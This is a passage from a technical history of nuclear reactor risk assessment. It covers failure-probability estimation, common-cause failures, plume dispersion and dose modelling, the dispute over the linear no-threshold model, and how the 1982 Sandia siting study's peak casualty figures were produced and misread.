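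Bayesian updating, which became standard in later assessments, combines the industry's record with the plant's own. The analyst expresses the industry's experience as a prior, a probability distribution for the failure probability p. The analyst then multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the plant's record for each possible value of p. Rescaling the product so that it totals 1 gives the updated distribution.

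Suppose an analyst estimates from industry records that a diesel fails once in 50 attempts to use it, and gives this estimate the weight of 50 attempts. A suitable prior is proportional to (1 − p)⁴⁸, with a mean of 0.02. The plant's diesels then fail in 5 of 100 tests. The likelihood is proportional to p⁵(1 − p)⁹⁵, so the updated distribution is proportional to p⁵(1 − p)¹⁴³. Its mean is (1 + 5)/(50 + 100) = 0.04, between the industry's 0.02 and the plant's 0.05. In the illustrative example with shared failures, this update raises the core damage frequency from 4.1 to about 10 per million reactor-years.

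Another analyst might give the industry record the weight of 500 attempts, with ten failures. The same tests would then produce a mean of (10 + 5)/(500 + 100) = 0.025 and a core damage frequency of 5.4 per million. The two analysts agree on every observation, but their estimates differ by almost a factor of two. More tests would bring the estimates closer together, but there may never be enough tests for a failure that nobody has ever seen.

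Expert judgement fills the remaining gaps. The 1975 team estimated that a reactor vessel would rupture once in ten million years, a figure that no record could confirm. It then checked how much an error would matter, and found that ruptures would have to be about 100 times more frequent to make a real difference to the total. Such a check is often more useful than a better estimate, but it doesn't help when a doubtful number dominates the result.

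Critics of the draft had questioned whether the method could predict failures at all, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's final version includes evidence on both sides. For the two reactor systems with enough operating experience to compare, the predicted and observed failure rates agreed within a factor of about two. A. E. Green, who ran a reliability service in Britain, reported that observed rates for some 50 system elements were within a factor of four of the predictions. NASA used similar methods but left out the numerical part because it had too little data. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that nobody could accurately predict the reliability of major new systems. Rasmussen's team replied that reactor systems used familiar components, which is a fair answer for pumps and valves. But none of these comparisons tested the frequency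 of a whole accident sequence, which depends on how failures combine.

### Failures with a shared cause

The most serious objection to the method is that failures are less independent than analysts assume. In the illustrative example, common failures made up 5 percent of failures but accounted for about 70 percent of the core damage frequency. Analysts rarely know well what share of failures are common.

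Rasmussen's team addressed dependence between failures in several ways. It drew shared components into the trees, as with the pump above, and gave each component the same label wherever it appeared. It looked for crews that serviced several machines and for accidents whose heat or steam would affect several systems. Where it suspected a link but could not find one, it recalculated the system's reliability as if the separate failures were a single failure, to see whether the result changed much. Of the 78 remaining sequences for Surry, 51 involved the failure of no more than one safety system, so dependence between systems could not affect them.

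The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study had no information about how likely safety systems were to fail together in an earthquake. For an earthquake as strong as the plant was built to survive, it gave a single system a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Two systems would both fail in 1 in 1,000,000 such earthquakes if their failures were independent, and in 1 in 1,000 if they always failed together. The team chose about 3 in 100,000, midway between these on a logarithmic scale, and stated an uncertainty of a factor of 30 either way. That range covers the whole span between the two extremes, so the estimate adds almost nothing to the two assumptions.

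Analysts now take the fraction of failures that are shared from databases. The beta-factor model works well for two components, but in a larger group it assumes that every shared failure disables every component. The alpha-factor model instead uses the fractions of failure events that involve one component, two components, and so on. *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment via Advanced Simulation-Informed, Socio-Technical, and AI-Driven Approaches* (Bui, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) argues that the events behind these numbers are few and hard to classify. The resulting averages may not fit a particular plant, and a new reactor design has no event data.

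They instead simulate the causes. They chose a small brass coupling in the oil system of an emergency diesel's turbocharger. Vibration can crack the coupling, especially if a mechanic has fitted it slightly out of line. They simulated the couplings on two diesels for 40 years in 12-hour steps, including inspections and repairs, and counted how often one or both failed. In the industry's data, 1.38% of diesel failure events involve both machines of a pair. The simulation gave about 0.23% for this type of failure, roughly a sixth as much.

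The effect on the overall estimate was tiny. The coupling accounted for only one of 52 recorded diesel failures, so Bui and colleagues kept the industry value for the other 51:

(1 × 0.0023 + 51 × 0.0138) / 52 = 0.0136.

At the industry rate, about 14 of every 1,000 failure events disable both diesels. That makes 28 shared failures out of 1,014 individual ones, so β is about 0.027. In the illustrative example, this gives 2.8 core damage accidents per million reactor-years, and the simulation's correction lowers that figure by less than 1 percent. Engineers would have to model many more parts before the method made much difference. The more useful finding is that uncertainty about how often mechanics make a bad repair affected the result more than uncertainty about how cracks grow. Engineers can't learn this from the historical averages, and it suggests where a plant should spend its money.

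At the same 2026 conference, Kee and Cheng, in *Reassessing Nuclear Risk Assessment Using Marked Point Processes and Discrete-Event Simulation*, argued that standard models exaggerate shared failures. They reason that tests and inspections reveal most faults, and engineers then find the cause and correct it in the other machines before an accident, so a shared fault seldom survives until the plant needs all of them. The simulated coupling slightly supports this. But the argument works only for faults that tests can reveal, and tests could not reveal one in Surry's one-way valves. Repairs can also create shared faults, as the coupling study assumes. Kee and Cheng offer no plant calculation to show which effect is larger.

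### Harmful actions and software

Fault trees handle errors of omission fairly well, because a procedure lists the steps that an operator might leave out. Errors of commission, which are harmful actions such as switching off a pump that the core needs, are harder to model because there are far more possible wrong actions than required ones. An operator who has misunderstood the situation may also take several wrong actions for the same reason, and so disable systems that the trees treat as separate.

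The 1975 team included some such errors, for example a technician miscalibrating several sensors in the same way. With later methods, analysts look for situations that would make a harmful action seem sensible, such as a misleading instrument combined with a procedure that doesn't fit. These methods are better for finding errors worth preventing than for estimating their probabilities reliably. Plants also keep introducing new influences on behaviour. Bui and colleagues point out that existing methods for estimating human error have no factor for how far operators trust AI-based maintenance advice, and they have designed simulator experiments to measure the effect of that trust.

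Software poses a different problem because it does not wear out, so a failure rate per hour has no obvious meaning. A program fails when an input exposes a mistake in its design. If four redundant channels run the same program, all four may fail on the same input, so adding more channels with that program does not protect against the mistake.

Analysts can estimate the probability that software will fail on demand by testing it, but to be 95 percent confident that the probability is no more than one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure. The tests must also resemble the conditions of a real accident, which are the hardest to reproduce. The usual responses are to model a software error as a shared failure of all the channels and to install a backup that works on a different principle. The backup reduces the risk even if the probability assigned to the shared failure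 is mostly judgement.

### Static trees and memoryless events

A conventional assessment describes an average year. It usually assumes that initiating events are memoryless, meaning that the chance of losing grid power tomorrow doesn't depend on what happened yesterday. It assigns each machine an average probability of being out of order, and the trees show which systems failed but largely leave out when.

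Averages can hide periods of high risk. Suppose one diesel in the illustrative plant is out of service for a two-week repair. During the repair, the core damage frequency is 0.03 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 60 per million reactor-years, about 15 times the average that includes shared failures. Those two weeks contribute more than half as much risk as an average year. If the repair falls in a storm season when grid failures are three times as common, the frequency during the repair rises to 180 per million.

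Kee and Cheng would replace the trees with a simulation that runs through time. It represents the plant's history as a marked point process, which is a random series of moments, each labelled with an event such as a pump failure, a fault found in a test or a storm cutting the grid. The computer jumps from one event to the next and updates the state of the plant. An accident happens in the simulation if an initiating event occurs while too many protective systems are out of action. After many runs, analysts can see how long the plant usually goes without an accident and which arrangements of equipment are most dangerous.

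Conventional methods can answer part of this objection. An analyst can set the missing diesel's failure probability to one and recalculate, as in the example above. Plant operators use such calculations to schedule maintenance. The 1975 study also accounted for some timing, such as whether power returned within an hour. Simulation has a clearer advantage when the order of events matters, or when one repair affects the chance of the next failure.

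The simulation also requires a lot of computing. At 4.1 core damage accidents per million reactor-years, a simulated 40-year plant life has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of ending in one. A straightforward program would have to run through about 600,000 plant lives to observe 100 accidents, enough for a statistical error of about 10 percent. Special sampling techniques can reduce the number of runs. Kee and Cheng acknowledge the computing required, and they list the additional data the method needs, including how failure rates change with time, how long repairs take and how well they work. Most plants have better records of when a pump failed than of how well it was repaired.

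### Causes missing from the list

Simulation does not account for accidents that nobody has imagined. Kee and Cheng point out that unknown ways of failing bias any such calculation, including their own, towards optimism, because a missing scenario contributes nothing to the total. Cautious assumptions elsewhere, such as counting partial success as failure, may offset this bias, but nobody can show that they do. Kee and Cheng would rely on established practice to prevent core damage, and would design the containment as if core damage had already happened. This is close to the rule the AEC drafted in 1965 and then weakened.

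Rasmussen's team admitted that it could not prove its list of accidents complete. Its best argument was that a reactor has a limited number of safety systems, and that the core can melt only if some combination of them fails, whatever starts the accident. An earthquake or a flood would therefore follow a path already in the event trees. This makes it less likely that the trees omit an entire type of accident, but it does not show that the frequencies are right, since an overlooked cause can make a known path much more likely.

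The study team had judged, without a calculation, that fires were unlikely to cause a large release. In March 1975, before the study was finished, a fire burned through electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The team then estimated how close the fire had come to damaging the core. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's final version of the study, fires like it would cause about one core melt in 100,000 reactor-years, or about 20 percent of the figure for all other causes together. The team left its total unchanged because the addition lay within the stated uncertainty.

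## 1975 onward: how a release is turned into a number of deaths

The 1975 team used a computer code called CRAC (Calculation of Reactor Accident Consequences) to calculate how many people a release would kill. Sandia National Laboratories refined it into CRAC2, which produced the 1982 Salem figure, and released a successor, MACCS (the MELCOR Accident Consequence Code System), in 1987. Young and Chanin report in *Overview of MACCS and MACCS2 Development Efforts* that the models in MACCS come largely from the 1975 study. All three codes start with the material that leaves the containment and trace it to the people it reaches.

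### The source term

The 1975 team sorted Surry's core melts into seven release categories. These three show the range:

| | Steam explosion breaks the containment | Pressure breaks the containment, or the release bypasses it | Fuel melts through the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases per million reactor-years | 0.9 | 8 | 40 |
| Start of release | after 2.5 hours | after 2.5 hours | after 10 hours |
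| Duration | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 10 hours |
| Share of the core's iodine released | 70% | 70% | 0.002% |
| Share of cesium | 40% | 50% | 0.001% |
| Share of ruthenium | 40% | 2% | 0.0001% |

About two-thirds of the core melts modeled for Surry fall into the mildest category, which releases 1/35,000 as much iodine as the other two. Failure of a pair of one-way valves accounts for about half the frequency in the middle column, because it would open a path around the containment.

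The timing and heat of a release matter as well as its quantity. A delay gives short-lived fission products time to decay and may give people time to leave, although the team allowed only an hour's warning in all three cases. The steam explosion would also release about 150 megawatts of heat. Hot gas rises, so the plume might pass over the nearest houses and come down farther away. In MACCS, a wind above a critical speed keeps the plume from rising.

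### Sampling the weather

A year of hourly weather records gives 8,760 possible starting times for a release. The code selects one, follows the recorded weather hour by hour, calculates the deaths, and then repeats the calculation for another starting time.

If a dangerous weather pattern occurs in only ten hours of the year, a random sample of 100 starting times has about an 89 percent chance of missing it. CRAC2 therefore sorted the hours into groups of similar weather, including rain at various distances from the plant, and sampled from every group. *Evaluation of Population Density and Distribution Criteria in Nuclear Power Plant Siting* (Young, 1994) reviews the Sandia calculations by Aldrich and colleagues, in which changing the site's weather record made little difference to the results up to the 99th percentile, but frequent rain could make the worst cases considerably worse.

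### How the plume spreads

The codes calculate the concentration of radioactive material in the air with the Gaussian plume formula, so called because the concentration falls away from the plume's centre in a bell curve:

χ(x, y, z) = [Q / (2π u σy σz)] × exp(−y² / (2σy²)) × [exp(−(z − h)² / (2σz²)) + exp(−(z + h)² / (2σz²))]

The symbols mean:

- χ is the concentration at a given point, in curies per cubic metre.
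- x is the distance downwind, y the distance to the side of the plume's centreline and z the height above the ground, all in metres.
- Q is the rate of release, in curies per second.
- u is the wind speed, in metres per second.
- h is the height of the plume's centre, including any rise due to heat.
- σy and σz are the standard deviations of the plume's spread sideways and vertically, in metres. Both grow with x, and they grow faster in turbulent air.

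The distance x affects the result only through σy and σz. The last exponential accounts for material that would otherwise spread below the ground, as if the ground reflected it back into the air. For a ground-level release, the concentration on the ground along the centreline reduces to Q / (π u σy σz).

The Briggs formulas, a standard set for open country, give a σy of 76 metres and a σz of 38 metres at a distance of one kilometre in ordinary cloudy or windy weather. At ten kilometres they give 566 and 150 metres. The product of the two is 29 times larger than at one kilometre, so the concentration is 29 times lower. On a still, clear night the air mixes much less, and the values at ten kilometres are 283 and 40 metres. For the same wind speed, the concentration there is then 7.5 times higher than in ordinary weather.

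The formula assumes flat ground and a steady wind, so it works badly in valleys, near coasts where sea breezes reverse, and close to large buildings. As the wind speed u approaches zero, the calculated concentration approaches infinity. The formula also needs a correction where a layer of warm air stops the plume from rising. MACCS treats that layer as a ceiling that reflects material downwards, and eventually assumes the material is evenly mixed between the ceiling and the ground.

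The assumption that the plume travels in a straight line is harder to fix. MACCS updates the wind speed, turbulence and rain every hour, but each part of the plume keeps the direction the wind had when that part left the plant. A plume moving at five metres per second takes more than two hours to travel 25 miles, and the wind may well turn in that time. A turning wind would spread the material over more land, which would lower the highest doses but expose towns that the modelled plume misses. Some of these errors cancel in an average over many weather cases, but they may not cancel in a peak value, which depends on a single case.

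Material also settles out of the plume as it travels. In dry weather, the amount that settles on each square metre per second equals the concentration near the ground multiplied by a deposition velocity, which the user chooses based on particle size. Rain removes material much faster. If it washes out 0.03 percent of the material still in the plume each second, about two-thirds comes down within an hour. People under the rain then receive a much higher dose from the ground, and those farther downwind receive less.

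### Where people are and what they do

The codes divide the land around the plant into 16 wedge-shaped sectors and use census figures for the number of people at each distance. They weight each sector by how often the wind blows into it.

Young's review shows how much this step affects the estimated number of deaths. Aldrich and colleagues modeled the same reactor and the same SST1 release at 91 sites, and the average number of early deaths ranged from 0.4 to 970. Latent cancer deaths ranged only from 230 to 8,100. Early deaths happen close to the plant, where one site may have a town and another only fields. Cancer deaths occur over a much larger area, where population differs less from site to site.

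In another test, Aldrich and colleagues arranged 940,000 people around a reactor in nine ways. The three arrangements with the fewest early deaths on average all had a large city within 17 miles. They moved the people who would have lived near the reactor into the city, leaving the surrounding land empty. The plume usually missed the city, and when it did reach it, it had thinned. A limit on average population density, which the NRC was then proposing, would not distinguish these arrangements from much more dangerous ones.

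The 1975 team based its evacuation model on records of evacuations from other kinds of accident. MACCS divides people into those who leave, those who take shelter and those who carry on as usual, and assigns each group its own level of protection from buildings or vehicles. Young compared evacuation speeds of 1.1 and 4.8 metres per second (about 2.5 and 11 miles per hour). For a reactor of the current type, the difference affected people within about five miles. A family two miles from the plant would need three and a quarter hours to get ten miles from it at the lower speed and 45 minutes at the higher. With an hour's warning, only the faster family would get that far before the release began. The codes calculate deaths from radiation doses, so they leave out deaths caused by the evacuation itself.

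### From contamination to dose

MACCS adds up the dose a person receives in seven ways: from the passing plume, from material on the ground, from material on the skin, from breathing the plume, from breathing dust the wind stirs up again, and from contaminated food and water. It calculates doses to separate organs because, for example, iodine collects in the thyroid while cesium irradiates the whole body.

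The code leaves out doses from food and water during the emergency phase, which can last up to a week. Over the following years, ground contamination and food become important. The dose then depends partly on when the authorities let people return, so any estimate of cancer deaths includes an assumption about government policy. The 1975 team assumed that people could live in a town if they would receive no more than 25 rem there over 30 years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report calculates that a limit of 50 rem would reduce the area that had to be vacated or cleaned up by a factor of four, but raise latent cancers by about 10 percent. A limit of 10 rem would make the area 2.5 times larger and lower latent cancers by about 10 percent.

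### Why early deaths fall so steeply

Acute radiation kills by destroying more cells than the body can replace, so a person needs a high dose to die this way. A common formula for the probability of death is

P(D) = 1 − exp[−0.693 × (D / D₅₀)^β],

where D is the dose, D₅₀ is the dose that kills half the people who receive it, and β sets the steepness of the curve. Codes usually also set a threshold below which nobody dies early.

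For an illustration, take D₅₀ = 510 rads, the value that Aldrich and colleagues used, and β = 5. Suppose that 1,000 people near a plant receive 600 rads, 4,000 receive 300 rads and 20,000 receive 100 rads. Their chances of early death are 79 percent, 4.8 percent and 0.02 percent, which gives

790 + 191 + 4 = 985 early deaths.

Halving the release would halve every dose. The same formula then gives 48 early deaths in the first group, six in the second and almost certainly none in the third. The total of 54 is about 95 percent lower than for the full release.

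Young's results show the same effect across two reactor designs. For the current design, the risk of early death fell a hundredfold between 0.4 and 3.5 miles from the plant and reached zero beyond ten miles. For an advanced design with a smaller release, there were no early deaths beyond 1.3 miles. Early-death estimates are very sensitive to the source term, which is also why they are close to zero in SOARCA, a later NRC study that calculated smaller and slower releases.

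### Why latent cancers add up

For cancer, the codes assume that risk rises in proportion to dose. Analysts can then multiply the collective dose, which is the sum of everybody's individual doses, by a single coefficient. The 1975 team's coefficient was equivalent to about 100 cancer deaths per million person-rem. (One person-rem is one rem to one person, or half a rem to each of two people.)

Suppose that two million people farther from the plant each receive 5 rem, which is the amount that American rules allow a nuclear worker in a year. None of them would die early. The collective dose is 10 million person-rem, so the estimate is

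10 × 100 = 1,000 cancer deaths.

Halving the release would reduce this number to 500. If the wind instead spread the same collective dose over ten million people at 1 rem each, the estimate would remain 1,000, though each person's risk would fall from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 10,000. Diluting the plume can therefore prevent every early death without changing the estimated number of cancer deaths.

The 1975 coefficient came from adjusting a National Academy of Sciences estimate twice. The Academy's report had extrapolated in a straight line from high doses. The 1975 team's panel of health consultants unanimously advised treating that line as an upper bound, because most people would receive low doses slowly. Following this advice roughly halved the estimate, and calculating cancers organ by organ then roughly doubled it. The International Commission on Radiological Protection has used a coefficient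 of about 500 per million person-rem since 1990, which would raise the 1,000 deaths in the example to 5,000.

### The 1975 death estimates

Analysts combine the results of separate weather cases into an exceedance curve. For example, a release that happens once in 100,000 reactor-years might cause no early deaths in 90 of 100 equally likely weather cases, 50 in each of nine, and 5,000 in the last. The frequency of at least 50 early deaths is then a tenth of the release frequency, or one in a million reactor-years, and the frequency of at least 5,000 is one in ten million. The mean across the 100 cases is 54.5 early deaths, and the peak is 5,000. The analyst repeats this for every release and adds the frequencies at each number of deaths to produce the curve.

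The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study combined releases, weather types and populations in 140,000 ways. Its largest death toll required three unlikely conditions at once. Somewhat less than 10 percent of core melts produced the largest release, the worst weather occurred less than 10 percent of the time, and fewer than 1 percent of sectors had a very high population. All three would coincide in fewer than one core melt in 10,000. At one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, that means fewer than one such accident per 200 million reactor-years, and the full calculation gave about one per billion.

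| Frequency per reactor-year | Early deaths, at least | Cancer deaths per year, at least | Cancer deaths over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | fewer than 1 | 170 | about 5,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 110 | 460 | about 14,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 900 | 860 | about 26,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3,300 | 1,500 | about 45,000 |

The last column is the yearly figure multiplied by 30, because the team expected most of these cancers between 10 and 40 years after the accident. The columns come from separate curves, so the deaths in one row need not come from the same accident. The team thought the true number of early deaths could be between a quarter of its estimate and four times its estimate, and the number of cancer deaths between a sixth and three times its estimate.

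For a fleet of 100 reactors, the study compared these results with other disasters in the United States:

| Event | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane crash | once in 2 years | once in 2,000 years |
| Fire | once in 7 years | once in 200 years |
| Explosion | once in 16 years | once in 120 years |
| Hurricane | once in 5 years | once in 25 years |
| Earthquake | once in 20 years | once in 50 years |
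| Meteorite | once in 100,000 years | once in a million years |
| 100 reactors | once in 100,000 years | once in a million years |

The reactor figures in this comparison include only early deaths. The team said it had no comparable estimates of delayed deaths from the other disasters. Leaving out delayed deaths is reasonable for an airplane crash but makes the comparison incomplete for reactors. By the study's averages, each year of operating 100 reactors would cause 0.003 early deaths and about two later cancer deaths, spread over about 30 years at 0.07 a year. The comparison therefore left out more than 99 percent of the deaths the team expected. Two deaths a year is still very few compared with the 112,000 Americans who died in accidents of all kinds in 1969, the year the team used.

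The August 1974 draft had counted even less. In 1975 a panel of the American Physical Society objected that the draft's death estimates covered only the first 24 hours after an accident. Radioactive cesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years, stays on the ground for decades and exposes large populations to small doses. If none of it washed away or sank into the soil, people living on contaminated land would receive about 7,900 times as much radiation from it over 30 years as on the first day. The final version, published that October, included this long-term exposure.

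### The dispute over the linear model

Scientists agree much more about the cancer risk from high doses than from low ones. Under the linear no-threshold model, risk is proportional to dose down to zero. If there were instead a threshold of 10 rem, the two million people in the example who received 5 rem each would suffer no extra cancers, rather than 1,000 or 5,000. For a large accident, most of the estimated deaths can depend on the choice between these two assumptions.

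Supporters of the model argue that radiation damages DNA even at low doses and that nobody has demonstrated a safe level. Critics reply that cells repair much of this damage, especially when the dose arrives slowly. The 1975 health panel found too little evidence for a threshold but enough to assume a smaller effect per rem at low doses. MACCS allows for this smaller effect by using one equation for high doses and another for low ones.

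Counting cancers is unlikely to settle the matter. Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that at doses below a few tenths of a rem, researchers struggle to separate radiation from other causes of cancer.

Cancer deaths caused by low doses are hard to detect among those that would happen anyway. Suppose two million people each receive half a rem. At 500 deaths per million person-rem, the linear model predicts 500 extra cancer deaths. About one in five Americans dies of cancer, so roughly 400,000 of these people would die of it anyway, and chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about 570. At a tenth of the dose, researchers would need a hundred times as many people to detect the effect equally well, and a small difference in smoking could hide it.

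Regulators have to choose a model anyway. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and the ALARA rule, which requires operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limits. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq (2026), the NRC concluded that the evidence does not support a dose below which radiation is categorically safe. Its proposal of 15 July 2026 keeps the linear model but drops ALARA.

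The NRC would instead require more protection as doses pass fixed levels. For example, employers would have to train workers who expect more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor those who might receive more than 0.5 rem. Operators would not need to analyse public doses below 0.025 rem a year, a quarter of the public limit. Above that level, they could compare the cost of protection with its benefit, using a value such as $5,200 for each person-rem avoided. At 500 deaths per million person-rem, this values an avoided death at about $10 million.

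The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the exposure standards for workers and the public were not changing (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). But doses could rise within those limits, which Pappas notes could affect people living near nuclear facilities. Under the linear model, which the NRC would keep, even doses too small to analyse carry some risk. If a million people each received 0.02 rem in a year, the model would predict about ten deaths from that year's exposure. The proposal concerns how doses from licensed operations are managed, so it gives analysts no reason to change how they estimate cancers after a hypothetical accident.

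The rule was still a proposal when Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, reported on it on 27 August, four days before public comments closed. There is no sign that the NRC has finalised it since. In October 2026 the agency finalised a different rule, on using test data from government demonstration reactors. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes that rule as the first major change to the agency's reactor regulations under Trump's order.

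## 1982: how the 100,000-death figure was produced and later revised

The Salem figure came out of a study of where to build reactors. In 1979 an NRC report recommended more remote sites, and in 1980, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, Congress called for a new siting policy. That July the NRC announced that it would write new rules, and it asked Sandia how much the population, weather and emergency response around a plant would matter in a severe accident. To compare sites fairly, Aldrich and colleagues needed to assume the same reactor and the same release at every site, although the real reactors at the 91 sites ranged from 50 to 1,285 megawatts.

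### What Sandia assumed

The SST1 release begins an hour and a half after the accident starts and lasts two hours. All of the core's xenon and krypton escape, along with 67 percent of its cesium, 64 percent of its tellurium and 45 percent of its iodine. SST1 resembles the 1975 category in which pressure breaks the containment or radioactive material bypasses it, but its release starts an hour earlier.

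Aldrich and colleagues assumed that everyone within ten miles would drive away at 10 miles per hour and that nobody farther out would evacuate. They weighted the delay before people set off at 30 percent for one hour, 40 percent for three hours and 30 percent for five. In SST1, the warning comes only half an hour before a two-hour release, so the release ends before people have left home in 70 percent of the weighted cases.

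For each site, CRAC2 simulated the release under about 100 sequences of recorded weather and printed a page of results. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Description of Risk and Risk Extremes in Sandia Siting Study* (1982), a staff briefing, includes the page for Allens Creek, a plant planned in Texas but never built. The mean was 31 early deaths. The chance of any early deaths was 11 percent, so the average when they occurred was about 270. The peak was 7,410 deaths, with a chance of about one in 41,000, so it contributed about 0.18 deaths to the mean, or less than 1 percent.

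### The printed table

Sandia gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) its raw output on microfiche in 1981. The collection has about 450 sheets, according to an NRC document record (2024). The Washington Post picked out the largest value for each plant and printed a table on 1 November 1982, while Sandia's report was still under review. The House subcommittee on oversight and investigations, chaired by Massachusetts Democrat Edward Markey, released its table the same day. Science News attributed the decision to Markey in its headline, *Markey Elects to Release Reactor Risks* (1982).

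These are the values for Salem, for Indian Point near New York City, and for Hatch, a plant in rural Georgia:

| Reactor | Power used (megawatts) | Peak early deaths | Peak early injuries | Peak cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salem 1 | 1,090 | 100,000 | 70,000 | 40,000 |
| Salem 2 | 1,115 | 100,000 | 75,000 | 40,000 |
| Indian Point 2 | 873 | 46,000 | 141,000 | 13,000 |
| Indian Point 3 | 965 | 50,000 | 167,000 | 14,000 |
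| Hatch 1 and 2 | 786 each | 700 | 4,000 | 3,000 |

The casualty figures for these reactors come from a copy in Greenpeace's *Consequences of a Nuclear Accident for US Nuclear Power Plants* and are the same in the copy published by NIRS. Each figure is the result for the standard 1,120-megawatt reactor, scaled to the actual reactor's power. Indian Point's two reactors are on the same site, so their peak figures differ only because Unit 3 is larger.

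The Greenpeace copy also lists the greatest distance at which anyone would die early, which for Salem is 20 miles. Wilmington, Delaware, is 18 miles north of the plant. The highest death counts generally come from rain falling on a population centre, so the 100,000 figure probably comes from a case in which the plume reached Wilmington in the rain. Wilmington was outside the ten-mile evacuation zone. The NRC's staff told the commissioners that the assumptions about emergency response exaggerated deaths in the extreme cases.

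Copies of the table disagree in places. For Catawba in South Carolina, Greenpeace lists 42,000 early deaths and 5,800 cancer deaths, while NIRS reverses the two numbers. *Figures From The CRAC-2 Report*, published by the Canadian anti-nuclear group CCNR, gives 100,000 for Salem, followed by "300,000 to 400,000" in brackets. CCNR explains that it multiplied by three or four because, according to the 1975 study, different criteria for collecting data would raise the estimates by that much. Sandia did not calculate the bracketed figures. NIRS defines early deaths as those from radiation "from causes other than cancer occurring within one year", which agrees with Sandia's definition.

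Adding the columns is also wrong, because CRAC2 calculated the peak for each kind of harm separately, and the weather that causes the most deaths within a year may not cause the most cancers. The peaks of 100,000 early deaths and 40,000 cancer deaths at Salem therefore do not imply a single accident with 140,000 deaths.

Readers also misunderstood the cost column, taking the $274 billion listed for Indian Point 2 as the damage from one accident. The number came from a draft of a second Sandia study, *Estimates of the Financial Consequences of Nuclear Power Reactor Accidents* (Strip, 1982), which gives a final value of $281 billion. Strip added up the possible cost of an accident in each of the plant's 32 remaining years, discounting later years. Multiplying that total by the yearly frequency of the release gives the expected cost over the plant's remaining life, which is about $2.8 million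 at a frequency of one in 100,000. Strip's average cost for a single SST1 accident there in 1982 was $17.2 billion, about a sixteenth of the printed number.

### How Sandia reached one in a billion

On 12 November Sandia National Laboratories wrote to the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, that the peaks had "no practical significance". It gave the chance of the peak at a particular plant as one in a billion per year. The NRC's staff had presented the same calculation to the commissioners two days earlier, in smaller steps:

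| Step | Chance, given the step before | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| The core melts | – | 1 in 10,000 |
| The containment fails and an SST1 release follows | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| At least one person dies early | 1 in 10 | 1 in a million |
| The weather and wind direction are those of the peak case | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |

The last two steps together give Sandia's figure of one in 10,000 for the weather. The staff's written statement was less clear. It put the chance of a large release "resulting from a full scale core melt" at one in 100,000, and anyone who read that as the chance given that a melt had occurred would have calculated a frequency 10,000 times too low. Bernero (1982) repeated the multiplication on 15 November in *Transmittal of Information on Sandia National Labs' Siting Guidance Study* to prevent confusion.

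Salem's peak adds only 0.0001 to the expected deaths per year, or one death every 10,000 years. The highest mean at any of the 91 sites was 970 early deaths per SST1 release, so Salem's peak is at least a hundred times its mean. At one release per 100,000 reactor-years, a mean of 970 would give about 0.01 early deaths a year.

The comparison is more exact for Indian Point 2, where Strip gives a mean of 648 early deaths after scaling for power. Multiplying that by an annual probability of one in 100,000 gives 0.0065 expected early deaths a year. The peak of 46,000 deaths, with an annual probability of one in a billion, contributes 0.000046 of this, or 0.7 percent, and the rest comes from less extreme weather.

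Cancer deaths make up more of the total than early deaths. For a standard 1,120-megawatt reactor at Indian Point, Strip's averages are 8,110 cancer deaths after an SST1 release, 587 after the next largest release (SST2) and 1.8 after SST3. The NRC's staff gave SST2 a frequency of two in 100,000 reactor-years and SST3 one in 10,000. Weighted by frequency, the three releases together would cause an average of about 0.09 cancer deaths a year, compared with 0.008 early deaths. SST2 adds almost nothing to the early deaths because each release would cause only 0.1 on average.

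### How reliable are the two factors?

Sandia multiplied two numbers of very different quality. The 1-in-10,000 probability for the weather is based on records, but it is still an approximation because one ten-thousandth of a year is only 53 minutes, so an analyst cannot simply count such cases in a year of hourly observations. The hourly data covered wind speed, air stability and rain, and came from 29 National Weather Service stations, each chosen because its weather resembled that at a plant. The wind direction came from a separate yearly summary for the plant site itself.

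To see how the two records combine, suppose that the right kind of rain falls in 14 hours of the year and that the wind blows towards the city one-sixteenth of the time. If rain and wind direction are independent, the chance of both in a given hour is about one in 10,000. But storms often arrive with winds from a particular direction. If that rain always came with a wind towards the city, the chance would be 16 times higher, and if it never did, the chance would be zero. Aldrich and colleagues found that the peak was about ten times less probable at a dry site than at a wet one.

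The release frequency is much less certain. The study "merely assumes" it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission briefing. The staff based its typical value of one in 100,000 on the risk assessments available at the time, and Aldrich and colleagues cautioned that such frequencies varied by factors of 10 to 100 with the design. Nobody had derived the value from Salem's own pumps, valves and operators. It was close to the nine large releases per million reactor-years that the 1975 team had calculated for Surry, but this agreement is weak evidence if the later assessments used similar methods and data.

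The next table shows what happens if the true frequency is 10 or 100 times higher:

| SST1 releases, per reactor-year | Peak case at Salem, per year | Early deaths a year from the Salem peak | Early deaths a year at Indian Point 2, all weather | Chance of at least one SST1 release from 100 reactors in 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.0001 | 0.0065 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.001 | 0.065 | 33% |
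| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 0.65 | 98% |

The middle row would be right if every core melt led to an SST1 release. The bottom row would be right if core melts were also ten times more frequent than the staff assumed. That might be true of one badly designed or badly run plant, but it is hard to believe of a whole fleet.

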